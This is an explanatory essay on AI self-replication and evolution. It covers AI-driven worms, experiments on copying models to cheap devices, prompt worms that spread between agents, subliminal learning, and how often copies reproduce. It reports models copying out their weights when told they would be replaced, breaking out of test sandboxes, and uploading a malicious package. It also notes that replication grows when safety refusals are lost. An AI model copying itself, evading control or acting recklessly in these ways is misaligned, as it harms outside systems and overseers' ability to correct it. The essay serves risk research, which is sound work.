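If the main obstacle to self-copying is the need for powerful machines, smaller models and weaker hardware should make it easier. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI-driven worm built around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses and left it alone for seven days, repeating this 15 times. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached a seventh generation. Machines too weak to run the model carried only the agent software, which sent its queries to stronger machines that the worm had already taken over.

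Earlier evaluations had rated models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues argue that the models could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge, which a good harness can supply. The harness also helped with the copying. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in a newsletter that the worm succeeded at the replication step 88% of the time with the help of ready-made tools. These results therefore reflect both the model and a harness that people wrote. But someone has to write the harness only once, and every copy can then include it.

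The worm also worked out a separate approach for each of a wide range of machines. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of methods, so defenders could stop them by repairing the flaws those methods exploited. The newer worm can adapt without natural selection, because a single copy can adjust its approach without any inherited change.

Anthropic published its own tests on 12 October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. They reported several separate experiments, none of which covered the whole process on real devices.

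In one experiment, researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that rate, a 300-word reply (around 400 tokens) would take about 17 minutes. The researchers set up the model themselves, so the experiment showed only that the devices can run it.

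A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it was tested on. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model's success rate at this task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. The notes are an inherited difference that makes copying more likely to succeed, and they required no change to the model's weights.

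The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, had to spread from one to the next. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that it reached all eight in four runs out of five and seven in the other. However, it installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say the experiment does not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. By the definition used here they are right, because GLM-5.2 did not set up a working copy of itself. The experiment does show that a model can repeatedly find a device, install something on it and continue from there.

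Zhou and Freeman also made the break-in step trivial, and they acknowledge, in a quote in La Nouvelle Tribune, that their result is an upper bound on success in the real world. They found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. For now, the models that can complete the cycle are too big to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that replicators carrying their own weights might follow soon after.

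Such a replicator would spread slowly. Volný reports that getting a smaller model running took 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. It would also have little computing power. A network the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet of more than two million hijacked devices, could hold roughly 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined power of at most about 40 high-end graphics processors. But it would be hard to switch off because it would have no central point of control.

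Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026) that it was an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider that AI models might spread on their own, but warned against reading the scenario as a prediction because nobody knows how likely it is. The experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, according to the dpa-AFX report *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026).

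### Agents that leave the weights behind

An AI system needs to copy its weights only if the copy has to run its own model. Some agents consist of a few text files that describe their character, memory and instructions, and free software that sends those files to a language model hosted elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses OpenClaw as its example of such an agent. These agents can reproduce by copying only the text files, which takes almost no ability and produces none of the heavy traffic that O'Reilly describes.

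An agent that copies only its harness and the harness's text depends on outsiders. Each copy needs access to a model, and often an account that someone pays for, so a company that hosts the model may be able to cut the copy off. *Personality self-replicators* compares the harm such agents might do to that of computer viruses, and does not present them as a likely threat to human existence. It suggests that evolution could make the problem worse quickly once it began. Selection would act on the agents' instructions and memories while the underlying model stayed the same.

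### Whether models copy themselves without being told

In the tests with the highest success rates, researchers told the models to copy themselves. There is less evidence on whether models tend to do so without being told, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

The broadest result comes from Zhang and colleagues (2025). Air and colleagues report that more than half of the language models in that study tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. Starting extra copies of a program is an ordinary way to handle more work on a cluster, so some of this behavior may be routine administration taken too far. That would still count as a copying tendency, but not as an attempt to escape.

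Air and colleagues also describe two studies of models that faced a threat. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The gap is strong evidence that the situation caused the behaviour, and the control figure suggests that the behaviour is otherwise rare.

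UK AISI has looked for the tendency without such triggers. According to Air and colleagues' summary, its December 2025 report on trends in advanced AI found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, although success in its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. When UK AISI published *RepliBench*, it suggested that models might be failing to escape human control more because they lacked the ability than because they lacked the motivation. That now looks less likely, because if the motivation had been common and only the skill missing, a twelvefold rise in success should have led to at least a few attempts.

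In a more recent Anthropic experiment, Claude agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, though nobody had asked them to. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, with competing tasks that all involved rewriting one shared piece of software. The malware copied its own code, not the model, so this isn't evidence that Claude tends to copy itself. It does show agents using self-copying as a means to an end, with no apparent interest in their own survival.

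### The 2026 test-environment incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These cases come closer than any laboratory study to showing what capable agents do with an open internet connection, and the published accounts do not describe any model copying itself.

OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the agent accessed a third-party system because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. In the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, a configuration error had left the tests connected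 to the internet, so the Claude models did not have to break out. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it. It had first tried to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an account, failed, and found a free email service instead. This is a small real-world example of a model getting around the kind of resource problem that stopped models in *RepliBench*.

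Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to have completed its chain several times. Yet Anthropic found only instances working alone on the exercise they had been given and pursuing no other goals. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. The search was not designed to detect copying, so it is weaker evidence about copying than its size suggests.

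Less reassuringly, the assessment reports what Anthropic called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete an exercise. In recreations of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. None of these exercises rewarded copying. An agent with the same habits might well copy itself if that would help it finish its task, just as the Claude agents with competing tasks turned to malware.

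### How low the threshold is, and what still blocks copying in the open

An AI system can copy itself with far less ability than superintelligence. In 2024, open-weight models could install themselves on a machine they had access to. By May 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters could also break into a weakly protected machine and then install itself there. That model runs on a graphics processor that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. An agent made of text files needs even less ability to copy itself.

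Sustained copying in the open is harder, because a system has to meet several conditions at once and keep meeting them. METR described this possibility in 2024 as the rogue replication threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade attempts to shut them down. According to *Resource acquisition*, METR's position is that the system must be misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), escape, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. In August 2025 METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way.

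That list gets shorter when a person starts the process. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and instructs it to spread doesn't need the model to be misaligned or to escape. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, and the models they tested are freely available. The origin of the copies makes little difference to natural selection, because copies that a criminal releases can vary and compete just as well as copies that a model made on its own initiative.

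Whoever starts the copying, the copies would need suitable machines. Machines that can run large models are scarce, and those suitable for small models are very slow. The copies would have to find machines without a researcher naming them, and get past defences that the tests left out. If they rented machines instead, they would need money and perhaps false identities, and models failed the identity checks in *RepliBench*. UK AISI expected this barrier to weaken as image generators improved, and smaller models are becoming more capable, so none of these obstacles looks permanent.

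Staying in operation is the step with the least evidence. The longest experiments ran for a week in a closed network whose owners did not fight back, and the four-machine chain ended after less than three hours. After the Mirai botnet of 2016, internet providers that quarantined infected customers saw 92% of the infections cleared within 14 days, against 74% without notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Cleaning at that speed would matter a great deal to a replicator that needs days to make each copy, because its numbers grow only while each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before it is removed. No published test has measured this average, called the reproduction number, on the open internet.

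## What copies inherit and how they come to differ

Selection can act only on copies that differ and pass on their differences, but copying an AI model's weights produces exact duplicates. When Air and colleagues had a model copy itself across four countries, each new machine received the same weights, harness and prompt as the last. If the chain had continued to a thousand copies, some would have landed on faster machines and made more copies than the rest. But a copy cannot pass on its machine, so its descendants would have had no lasting advantage.

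Small differences between copies could have arisen even in these experiments. In the version that ran in rounds, the researchers saved each machine exactly as an agent had left it and started the next round from that state, so any quirk of the installation carried over. A minority of agents, most often those running Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen's weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying the file on their own machine. They got whatever version the site offered that day, which might not have been the one their predecessor used.

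Copying errors would also create differences, as they did for Spiegelman's RNA and Ray's digital programs. Hintze built small language models that cannot copy their own files. To reproduce, each model writes out from memory a text that Hintze calls its genome. The computer runs this text as a program, which trains a new model to write the same text. Every writing error is a mutation. Of the 60 genomes that one lineage wrote over three generations, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 all failed to produce a working model, because almost any change to program code breaks it.

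Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One model in the new lineage wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment and still reproduced. All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

In later experiments, selection improved these models but also reduced their errors, because most mutations are harmful and lineages that make fewer of them leave more working offspring. Organisms can't reduce their error rate to zero, but a language model can by memorising its genome. It then keeps reproducing but stops evolving. When Hintze had models mutate and copy their own weights instead, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled.

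Copying errors are therefore an unpromising source of variation for large models. But people and agents routinely change AI systems on purpose, and a working system includes much more than its weights.

### What a copy can inherit

In a letter to *PNAS* about the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that could persist from one AI system to the next. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is. The parts of a system differ a good deal in how they pass from copy to copy:

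| What a copy inherits | Who copies it | How faithfully | What changes it | Do later copies keep the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers, downloaders, or an agent that can reach the file | Exactly | Further training or merging | Yes, if they come from the changed file |
| Fine-tuned version | Developers and downloaders | Exactly, once someone has saved it | New training data | Yes |
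| Merged version | Developers and downloaders | Exactly, though it blends its parents | The choice of parents and their proportions | Yes |
| Adapter | Anyone who has the matching model | Exactly | Training | Yes, while people keep loading it |
| System prompt | People who set up agents, or agents that install copies | Exactly if software copies it, loosely if a model rewords it | Edits by people, the agent or an outsider | Yes, if the copy starts from the edited text |
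| Memory files | Whoever copies the agent's folder | Exactly, but many new agents start with none | The agent's everyday work | Only if someone copies the files |
| Skill and tool files | People and agents who install them | Exactly | Authors' updates and agents' edits | Yes, for those who install the changed version |

Fine-tuning is the simplest way for identical copies of a model to come to differ. If a thousand developers download the same model, one might train it further on legal documents and another on children's stories. Any model built on the legal version inherits its legal training. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually versions of the same original, often by averaging them. A merged model has two or more parents, so traits that arose in separate lineages can end up together. Rana and Singh report that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that adapters, fine-tuned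 versions and merges should count as genetic material.

An adapter is a small add-on file that modifies a model without replacing its weights. One layer of a model might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. The most common type of adapter, the LoRA adapter, stores the change to that grid as two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which the computer multiplies together. The two thin grids hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Adapters therefore take little computation to make, take up little storage and are easy to swap, but each one works only with the model it was made for.

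The system prompt is the text that a harness places before every conversation to tell the model what role to play. A typing error in it rarely matters, so a prompt, unlike ordinary machine code, can accumulate many changes and still work.

Memory files let copies inherit acquired traits, which animals mostly cannot do. A blacksmith's children are not born with the strength their parent gained from work, but an agent that copies its folder to a new machine passes on everything it has written there. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research names this kind of inheritance as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. For example, a small model in Anthropic's replication tests succeeded more often when each generation passed its notes to the next.

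Skill files tell an agent how to do particular tasks, and tool files contain programs for it to run. Both can move between agents that have nothing else in common. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a service called EvoMap that lets agents share and inherit strategies through a "Genome Evolution Protocol". Sharing can also remove differences. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, every agent follows instructions in the platform's own files, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). When the platform edits one of those files, all the agents get the new instructions at once, so the edit creates no difference between them for selection to act on.

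### Text that spreads between agents

A piece of text can have descendants if agents that read it pass it on. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with a worm named Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. Air and colleagues describe it as a prompt that spreads between applications through retrieval, a technique in which an application stores incoming text and later shows relevant pieces of it to the model. Also in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed malicious prompts passing between cooperating agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in attacks of this type the software does the copying, because the shared memory stores text word for word. The text therefore doesn't vary between copies.

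Agents can also do the forwarding themselves. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. A single message asking agents to forward it reached all six agents in the test group. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent chose the next recipient, and nobody stepped in after the first message. In a separate test, one agent added text supplied by an attacker to its own system prompt. If someone later copied that agent, the copy would inherit the change, even though neither the agent's owner nor its developer made it.

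Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what happens to an idea when agents pass it on in their own words. In their main set-up, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages for ten turns each. The harness then erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files, which included a memory file and an instruction file that the harness inserted into the system prompt. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the idea and enough direction to make the agent spread it when it next started. Infected agents then met new agents, and the researchers followed some ideas through ten such steps.

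Many ideas kept spreading while their content changed. A text calling on agents to defend the rights of AI systems lost any mention of rights and kept only a promise that each agent would treat the next as real. A claim that agents owed their existence to American technology became a remark about the processor and operating system they were running on. The researchers found that ideas changed because infected agents often added the text to their existing instructions, where it mixed with the personality described there, and because agents summarised it in their own words, usually making it easier for other agents to accept.

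Rewording of this kind meets Lewontin's conditions. Suppose agent A explains an idea to B and C, and each writes it into its own instruction file. B leaves out one detail and C keeps it. When B next starts, it reads its own file rather than A's version, so the agents it persuades get the idea without the detail, while those C persuades get it with the detail. There are now two variants with separate lines of descent, and if agents accept one more readily than the other, it will spread faster. If the idea had been forwarded exactly, B and C would have had the same text, and only luck could have made one's copies spread further than the other's.

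Selection doesn't cause all of the change, however. If every agent softens an idea when repeating it, the idea grows milder at each step even when all versions spread equally well. Rewording can also be too inaccurate for selection to accumulate changes. If each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping a particular point, only about 35% of chains of retellings still contain it after ten steps. At 99%, about 90% do.

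The texts that spread most reliably avoided this loss. To find them, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidate texts, scored each by how well it passed through two steps, and repeated the process with the best. Several of the winning texts told agents to copy them word for word, and the infection rate stayed almost constant from step to step. Hintze similarly saw selection reduce copying errors. But the scoring rewarded texts that kept their content, so exact copying partly reflects what the researchers selected for. The researchers also found some evidence that the texts kept adapting during longer runs without such scoring.

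Where an agent stores the text matters as much as what the text contains. Among texts designed to make agents carry out some action, 88% of infections went into the instruction file, and those agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rest went only into other files, and those agents infected the next one 17% of the time. Usually they never mentioned the idea. It was still in their files, but it had little effect because the harness did not include it in the model's input, much as a cell can carry a gene that it does not use.

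Some models were also much easier to infect than others. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own instruction file and warned the other agent. A short warning in the instruction file stopped the spread almost completely. The researchers then ran 15 more rounds of their search with the warning in place, testing over 150 texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond a single step.

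Results from a real network are weaker still. Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts made up to 18 March. After they removed one large spam campaign, about 2,000 of the remaining 700,000 or so posts looked like attempts to start something self-spreading, and these came from only about 400 accounts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at matching intervals produced nearly all the activity. A few other agents followed the request to repost, but they soon stopped after the seven did. One case, an invented religion, lasted slightly longer, possibly because it also interested human readers.

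*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that interaction on Moltbook is either "a social-media-shaped surface without sustained exchange" or a kind of social behaviour very unlike human conversation. If the first is right, ideas have little chance to pass from agent to agent. This doesn't apply to the personas that users carry from one chatbot to another, since people do that copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a simulated version of Moltbook and searched for a text that would spread well through posts alone, but they didn't find one. Agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts crowded the text out.

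### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agents can pass a trait to one another without mentioning it. In experiments by Weckbecker and colleagues, cited by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ordinary conversations containing carefully chosen words shifted other agents' preferences for animals. That work builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, so subliminal learning might pass a trait to a new model even if nobody copied the weights and the text never mentions the trait.

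The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, either through its system prompt or by fine-tuning.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any output that does not fit the required format, which in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of it.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers and ask it about animals.

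The student then names owls more often than a comparable model does, though the data it was given contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer with code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work that found the method can also transfer abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

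In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or behave in closely matching ways. They also proved a result that helps to explain this condition. A model's output depends on its weights, and near any starting point the effect of small changes is roughly linear. Let t be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of numbers that converts a change in weights into a change in output. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jt. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match the teacher's output moves by an amount proportional to JᵀJt, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

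t · JᵀJt = |Jt|²

A square cannot be negative, so a sufficiently small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input is about. The step may not move the student at all if the teacher's change doesn't affect its output on that input. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the two Js no longer combine into a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers small steps, so it explains why transfer is possible but does not predict how strong it will be after full training.

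Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait lasts by repeating the process for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters on 90 examples until it named owls every time. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated, trained another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on. The share of answers naming owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% by the tenth, averaged over three lineages. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate, on average.

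Vo and colleagues chose two of these three lineages because much of their teachers' output passed the filter, so the three are not a random sample. They had trained eight teachers in the same way, apart from random differences, and the share of a teacher's output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left its student little to learn from and the trait died out.

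When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped naming owls entirely, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers. The model had inherited the trait without expressing it, so someone who tested it only in that setting would have concluded that the trait was gone.

Inheritance through unrelated data is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often became more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, as well as or instead of the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher's preference for one gemstone colour might give the student a preference for a similar colour. These errors create variation, but they are less random than the misspellings in Hintze's genomes because related traits tend to change together.

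Two disputes affect how common this route is likely to be, and the first is about whether it depends on adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect appeared only when students trained through LoRA adapters, peaked at an intermediate adapter size, and vanished when training changed all the weights. It describes the effect as an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when training changed all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Adapters are therefore not strictly necessary, but a result from such a small model is weak evidence that the effect is robust in large ones.

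The other dispute is over whether teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in specific ways, and counted a student as having picked up the teacher's preference only if it showed that preference more strongly than every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a separate model family, 14% passed, with a gain of 2.5 points. A shared base model is therefore not required, but it makes a large difference with number sequences.

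Sharing a base model made much less difference with another common method, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of the animal words. In one test between two Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing transferred after the researchers excluded those words. This method gives the student far more information about the teacher than filtered numbers do, and so more opportunity to inherit unintended traits.

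### Agents that edit their own instructions

Mutations in organisms and in Tierra occur whether or not they help. Agents can produce directed variation, because they can notice that something went wrong and rewrite their instructions to prevent it from happening again. The change may still be a mistake, but it is much more likely to help than a random one. If four in five edits leave the agent working, 51% of lineages survive three edits in a row, compared with 0.8% when only one in five random changes is harmless.

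Several systems built in 2026 do this while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), an agent from Meta stores reflections on past tasks and consults them before new ones. After each task, it uses the result to revise the reflections it consulted, which can correct lessons that were too general or are out of date. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), the model proposes a new version of its harness based on the current one and evidence from recent work. A separate evaluation accepts the new version only if it is valid, improves current performance and preserves what worked before.

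Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues introduced in 2026, alternates between acting and refining, according to *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026). Rana and Singh report that the agent can revise its prompt, skills, memory and subagents (helper agents that it directs) during one continuous run, and can combine this with updates to the model itself. They cite Continual Harness as a reason to start assessing AI systems for their capacity to evolve.

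None of this is natural selection while only one agent is involved, because editing its own instructions doesn't give an agent descendants. *Harness Continual Learning* uses an evaluation to choose among variants, but only to decide what one agent will use next. The edits are inherited when someone copies the edited files to a second agent, or when an agent copies them while setting up a copy of itself. Each copy can then make its own edits, and selection can act on any differences that result.

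Directed variation isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement either, because that requires each round of changes to make the next more effective. An agent with fixed weights can learn to avoid old mistakes without getting better at designing its next set of instructions. If its edits do improve its editing, the process becomes recursive, but it is still limited by what the unchanged model can do with better instructions. Updating the model as well, as Continual Harness allows, removes that limit and makes directed variation much more like recursive self-improvement. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that feedback can fail to sustain improvement, so an agent that repeatedly edits itself may not keep improving.

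Selection does not need the edits to increase ability. An agent that keeps losing work when its machine restarts might write itself an instruction to leave a backup running elsewhere, which is the replicating trait described earlier. That would solve a reliability problem without making the agent more capable. Agents can also deliberately remove such traits, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it deleted the self-spreading text from its own instructions.

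## When a trait that produces more copies spreads

An inherited instruction to keep a backup running becomes more common when agents that carry it leave more surviving copies, on average, than agents that lack it, whether or not the total number of agents grows. Twentieth-century biologists worked out the math of how traits spread and how populations grow, and most of it applies to AI systems without change.

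### How many machines a copy has to reach

For an AI system that spreads by breaking into machines, the reproduction number is the number of suitable machines a copy tries before someone removes it, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed:

reproduction number = machines tried × success rate

A suitable machine is one that can run the model and has a weakness the model might exploit. In laboratory tests by Air and colleagues, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 33% of the time. At that rate, a copy has to try about 3 suitable machines to replace itself, and more for the population to grow. The larger Qwen model succeeded 6% of the time in the third round of a chain, and at that rate a copy has to try about 17 to replace itself.

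These thresholds are rough because the samples were small. The 33% comes from 16 successes in 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 48%, which puts the threshold between about 2 and 5 machines. The larger model also scored 6% when each copy had to launch the next attack itself, but that was 2 successes in 32 runs, so the threshold there could plausibly be between 5 and 58 machines.

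The rates also leave out runs in which the model refused. In the third round, the larger model refused 327 times out of 421. If refusals count as failures, its success rate drops to 1.4%, and a copy has to try about 70 machines to make one new copy. A variant that had lost its safety training would therefore leave more copies in this setting. In the four-country chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so a prompt wording that caused fewer refusals would also have left more copies.

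Copies on powerful servers would probably have enough time to reproduce. Organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for that long would make 240 attempts, which gives a reproduction number of about 14 at a 6% success rate and 80 at 33%. Both are far above 1, but they assume that the copy always has another suitable machine to try.

That assumption is the main reason the laboratory rates overstate how well copying would work in practice. The researchers supplied suitable machines and named the target in the prompt, though the model had to find the weakness itself. If one reachable server in 1,000 were suitable, a copy would have to examine about 3,000 to find three. Defences would also lower the success rate. If they stopped nine attempts in ten, the smaller Qwen model's rate would fall from 33% to 3.3%, and a copy would need 30 suitable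 machines instead of 3. O'Reilly, in Futurism, expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

The laboratory rates may be too low in one respect, because Air and colleagues did not tune the prompts or the harness for any particular model. Many runs failed late because the agent ran out of room for text in its working memory or a file transfer timed out, and better software could fix both problems.

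### When removal is fast enough

The speed of removal matters much more for cheap household devices, where copying is slow. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double its numbers. The clean-up after the Mirai botnet gives some idea of how quickly its copies might be removed. Within 14 days, 92% of infections were gone with quarantine and 74% without notification. If infections disappear at a steady rate, a copy lasts 5.5 days on average in the first case and 10.4 days in the second.

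Such a population grows only if its unchecked doubling time is shorter than 3.8 days with quarantine or 7.2 days without. A doubling time of "days" could be above or below either limit, so ordinary clean-up might decide whether a slow replicator spreads or dies out. Manufacturers can also reduce the number of targets. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman's example that devices with default passwords no longer comply with British rules.

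Growth also slows as machines run out. If each copy makes two more while suitable machines are plentiful, growth stops once copies occupy half of them, because half of all attempts then reach a machine that already has a copy. In an average run among 33 machines, the worm that Guan and colleagues built gained elevated access to 23.1 machines, copied itself to 20.4 and reached the fifth generation. Each copy would have made about 1.5 new ones if all had made the same number.

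The final total alone is a poor measure of how fast the worm could spread. If a run ends with 21 copies including the first, then 20 of them have a parent, so each copy made 0.95 new ones on average. Any outbreak that stops ends with an average just below 1, however fast it grew at the start. A worm can also gain new targets when new vulnerabilities are published. Guan and colleagues' worm read the advisories for three vulnerabilities published after its model's training data ended, and exploited them.

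### The Palisade simulator

Palisade Research has published a simulator that extrapolates from Air and colleagues' results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it chains copies together using the copying times and success rates measured in the laboratory, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With Claude Opus as the copier, it projects 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

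At that rate, the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes and would reach 169 million after another 12 hours. Each copy in the Opus experiments needed two Nvidia H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so even the first 13,000 copies would need 26,000 of them.

The projection also depends on how often the copies succeed at copying themselves. Opus succeeded in 81% of its runs, but it was installing a Qwen model, which succeeded in 19% of its own. The Decoder reports that the smaller Qwen model's chain took about 50 minutes per copy. Fourteen rounds of 50 minutes would produce about 4,000 copies if every copy succeeded 81% of the time, but only about 45 if the original succeeded 81% of the time and its copies 19%. The simulator is therefore best read as a calculation of what an Opus-level model could do if it could copy its own weights and never ran out of machines.

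### How a trait's share changes

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The average can shift for two reasons: carriers may leave more copies than others do, and copies may differ from the system they came from. Harris derives it at the start of his paper on self-designing AI systems. In words, it is:

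change in the average = (covariance of trait and copies left ÷ average copies left) + average change from parent to copy

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of the two quantities multiplied together for each individual, minus the product of their separate averages. The last term counts every copy once, so parents with many copies have more weight in it.

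If 10 of 100 AI systems carry a trait and leave 3 copies each, while the other 90 leave 1 each, the next generation has 120 systems. Of these, 30 carry the trait, so its share rises from 10% to 25%. The Price equation gives the same answer. With the trait scored as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the average of trait times copies is 0.3. The average number of copies is 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × 0.1 from 0.3 gives a covariance of 0.18. Dividing that by 1.2 gives 0.15, a rise of 15 percentage points.

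Now suppose a fifth of the carriers' copies lose the trait. Then 6 of the 30 copies lack it, which is 5% of the total of 120. The second term is therefore −0.05, and the share rises only to 20%.

The equation holds whether or not the population is growing. If every system left half as many copies, the next generation would have 60 systems, 15 of them carriers, which is again 25%. Ordinary systems would then have a reproduction number of 0.5 and carriers 1.5, so the trait could save a population that was otherwise dying out.

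The equation also holds when the trait doesn't cause the extra copies. If the ten carriers also happened to end their answers with a joke, that habit would rise to 25% too. Selection can therefore spread a feature of a popular AI system, harmless or harmful, just because it came with whatever made the system popular.

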